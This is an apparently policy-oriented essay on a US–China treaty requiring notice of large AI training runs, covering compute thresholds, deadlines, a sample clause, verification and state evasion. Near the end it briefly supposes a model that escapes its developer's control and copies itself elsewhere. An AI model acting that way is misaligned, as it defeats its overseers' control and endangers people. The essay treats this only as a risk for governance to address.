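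National law has to specify what triggers the duty to notify, and a developer's planned use of compute is a better main trigger than a model's capabilities. Compute is a weak proxy for danger, but a company knows its plans early and two governments can define a computing operation in the same way. They would find it much harder to agree on when a model "can break into well-defended networks", especially if each suspected the other of choosing a definition that favored its own companies. Capability can still serve as a second trigger, which would apply when the developer's safety committee finds in writing that a model has reached the specified level.

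Lawmakers also have to choose between fixed deadlines and words such as "without delay". Fixed deadlines are better if they run from events that are easier to date than the moment it "becomes known", under Article 52, that a model will cross the threshold. A treaty could set two deadlines, much like the event-based alternative to the American quarterly reports. The first would require notice within a set time after a company first commits money or chips, and the second would require it at least a set time before training starts. Under the second, a company that decides late might have to wait before it can train.

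A treaty would have to specify which country must declare a training run, a question that national laws can mostly ignore. A company in one country can rent chips in another, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres for that reason, according to The Straits Times. A developer could avoid a duty that fell only on its home country by moving its headquarters to a country outside the treaty, while the government of the country with the data centre might not know what the developer was doing there. Requiring both countries to declare the run would add one form and let the recipient compare two accounts of it, much as the OPCW compares exporters' figures with importers'.

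### From the government to other states

A government could send its notices directly to the other parties or to a treaty body. Two countries can exchange notices with almost no new infrastructure, and the incident channel could carry them, but each side then has to give its plans to its main rival. A treaty body can read the full notice and share only part of it with the other parties, but it takes years to build and both governments have to trust it. The two countries also seem to want different forums. Trump rejects global regulation, while 玉渊谭天 wants AI governance discussed in a broader framework, with more countries taking part.

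A minimal notice might contain the developer's name, the planned compute, the month training starts, and the date the model is expected to cross the threshold. A full notice would add the site, the number and type of chips, the security measures, and the tests planned for the model. Inspectors need these added details, but a spy would also want them most. The sensible division is to send only the minimal notice abroad and keep the rest with the national regulator, where inspectors could ask to see it. Even the minimal notice would contain more information than the AI Office receives in an Article 52 notice, because it includes dates.

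### How anyone would check

Suppose a government declares that Heron 2 will train on 100,000 H100s for 60 days. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs 140 megawatts and will use about 200 gigawatt-hours over the run. Satellites can photograph a building of that size and its power lines, and the grid operator's records show how much electricity the site drew and for how long. If the site ran at full power for 120 days instead of 60, the other parties to the treaty would have reason to ask why.

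A data centre's electricity use shows how hard its chips worked, but training a model can look much like answering customers' questions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more direct method, in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the record. This would need changes to the chips' software and secure hardware, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with either. For the first years of a treaty, the parties would probably have to make do with power records, purchase records, site visits and whistleblowers.

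### A sample clause

The following clause, invented for illustration, combines these choices.

> 1. Each Party shall declare every training run planned to bring a model's cumulative training compute above the quantity in Annex A, if the run uses computers on its territory or the developer is established there. This applies to runs by public bodies, including armed forces.
>
> 2. The Party shall submit the declaration to the Secretariat within 14 days of the first commitment of funds or computers to the run, and at least 30 days before the run begins.
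>
> 3. The declaration shall give the developer, the planned compute to two significant figures, the month the run will begin, the date the model is expected to cross the Annex A quantity, and the country where the computers are.
>
> 4. The Party shall report within 5 days a cancellation, or a change that moves the crossing by more than 7 days. Within 30 days of the end of the run, it shall report the compute actually used.
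>
> 5. The Party shall declare within 5 days a developer's written finding that a model is likely to reach a capability listed in Annex B, whether or not the developer intends to release the model.
>
> 6. A Party that suspects an undeclared run may request an explanation, which is due within 10 days. If the explanation does not resolve the matter, the Secretariat shall inspect the site.
>
> 7. The Secretariat shall propose new values for the Annexes every year. They take effect after 90 days unless a quarter of the Parties object.

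In the Heron 2 example, Annex A sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The developer commits its money on 16 April for a run that starts on 1 July in a rented data centre abroad and crosses the threshold on 24 July. Both its home country and the host country must declare the run by 30 April. Their national laws would have to give the developer less time, perhaps seven days, so that officials have a week to prepare the declarations. The Secretariat receives two declarations of a 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP run, at least 62 days before training starts and 85 days before the run crosses the threshold.

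On 20 May the developer finds that it can use 400,000 chips and finish the same run in 15 days. The run will now cross the threshold earlier, on 6 July, so both governments must report the change by 25 May. Training ends on 15 July, and the figure for the compute actually used is due by 14 August. If the developer's researchers write in June that Heron 2 will probably be able to break into well-defended networks, and Annex B lists that capability, the governments have five days to declare the finding.

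The clause would delay a developer that decides late. If the developer commits its money on 25 June and both governments send their declarations the same day, training still cannot start until 25 July, 24 days later than the developer wanted. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for that time, at $1.80 per chip per hour, would cost about $104 million. The developer would presumably use the chips for something else, but it would still object, and with some reason, because a compulsory wait begins to resemble a licence. The parties could shorten the notice period from 30 days to 5, as the chemical treaty does for late plans, but some notices would then arrive barely before training.

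### State and military projects

Domestic notice laws bind companies. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and American officials probably wouldn't expect the Pentagon to register with California. If a treaty only passed on what companies report, a government could avoid giving notice of its most dangerous project by moving it into a military laboratory.

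Paragraph 1 of the sample clause covers armed forces for this reason, but it is the paragraph negotiators are most likely to cut. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. It exempts five countries, including the United States and China, though they accept some inspections voluntarily. An AI treaty on that model would exempt the two countries that matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it applies the same rules to every member, including to the small quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals that armed forces make to test protective equipment.

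The 1988 missile agreement shows that rivals can agree to give notice even of military activity. But each side could already see the other's launches, so it gave up little by announcing them, and an unannounced launch might have looked like an attack. A military AI training run is easier to hide and unlikely to be mistaken for an attack, so governments have less reason to declare one. A treaty that covered only civilian runs would still be useful while private companies build the most capable models, but it would lose that value if governments took over the work.

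### What a notice gives away

According to The Straits Times, Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who thinks this way will not want to tell Beijing when the next large training run starts. The notice might help a rival time a theft or sabotage, or prompt it to start its own run sooner.

A government could deposit an encrypted declaration of its planned training runs with the treaty body and open it only if later accused of hiding a run. This would keep the plans secret but give other governments no advance warning, so the declaration could only serve to prove compliance. A better compromise is for the Secretariat to read the notices and tell the other parties only how many runs each country has planned for the next six months and their approximate scale. If only a few companies can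 afford such runs, other governments could still guess much about the plans.

Some disclosure also benefits the country that gives notice. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that it was not deliberately attacking if an AI agent got into the other's infrastructure. A government that had said in June that a company would test hacking agents in July would have a more credible explanation than one that first mentioned the test after the intrusion. This is a reason to add notice of dangerous tests to the US–China channel, perhaps before adding notice of training runs. A notice of a test would not have to reveal how capable the model is.

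### Runs that nobody declares

A state that intends to cheat will not send a notice. A training run is easier to hide than Iraq's nuclear programme was, because it needs only a data centre, and many countries have plenty of those for ordinary business.

How serious this is depends on the threshold. A run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 60 days draws 140 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about 23 days and draws 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out from other customers' use in a large data centre. Satellites and power records are therefore more useful for checking notice at 10^26 than for enforcing a ban at 10^24, which is why Scher and colleagues need to track the chips themselves. Chip records have gaps too, because smuggled chips would be missing even from inventories that owners report honestly. In November 2026 the US government was investigating possible smuggling of AI chips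 to China, according to Mint.

Random inspections would catch some cheating. Suppose inspectors visit a tenth of all large data centres each month and can always recognise a training run. The chance of catching a single two-month run is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. A state that carried out six such runs in a row would have a 72% chance of being caught at least once. These are overestimates, because inspectors will sometimes be fooled. A treaty could therefore probably deter a long secret programme, but not a single decisive run.

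The duty still helps if another government discovers an undeclared training run. The missing declaration is itself a breach, as the IAEA argued over Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous.

### Keeping the threshold current

Treaties change slowly. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add that family of agents to Schedule 1. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 10^25 FLOP after 27 months, so a treaty with a 10^26 FLOP threshold would no longer cover it by the time an equally slow amendment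 took effect.

A technical annex that changes unless enough members object, as in paragraph 7, would be faster. It would work less well between two countries, since each would want a veto. They could instead agree on a formula at the start, such as halving the threshold every year unless both decide otherwise. But chips are getting cheaper and companies are training more large models, so a falling threshold would bring in many more notices each year. A treaty might limit this by requiring full declarations only for a developer's largest run so far, and an annual count of the others. The capability trigger in paragraph 5 gives some protection in either case because it does not depend on the amount of compute, but it works only if the developer has checked for the capability.

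### Notice without consequences

The simplest objection to a notification treaty is that a country could comply fully and still carry out a reckless training run, as long as it declared the run on time and in the correct form.

That is true of the run itself, but other governments could still use the 85 days in the Heron 2 example to warn the operators of their power grids and hospitals and to have their own specialists look for flaws that such a model might exploit. If the model is dangerous because it finds such flaws, this preparation might prevent a good part of the harm. It would do much less against a model that escapes its developer's control and copies itself elsewhere.

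Breaches of the duty to notify are harder to deal with. The IAEA's board could refer Iran to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China would each veto any attempt there to punish them for an undeclared training run. That leaves measures the other side can take alone, such as restricting chip sales, stopping its own notices or publishing what it knows. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons, so it has less left to threaten. It also has less to offer in return for honest notices, unless it is willing to relax some of those restrictions.
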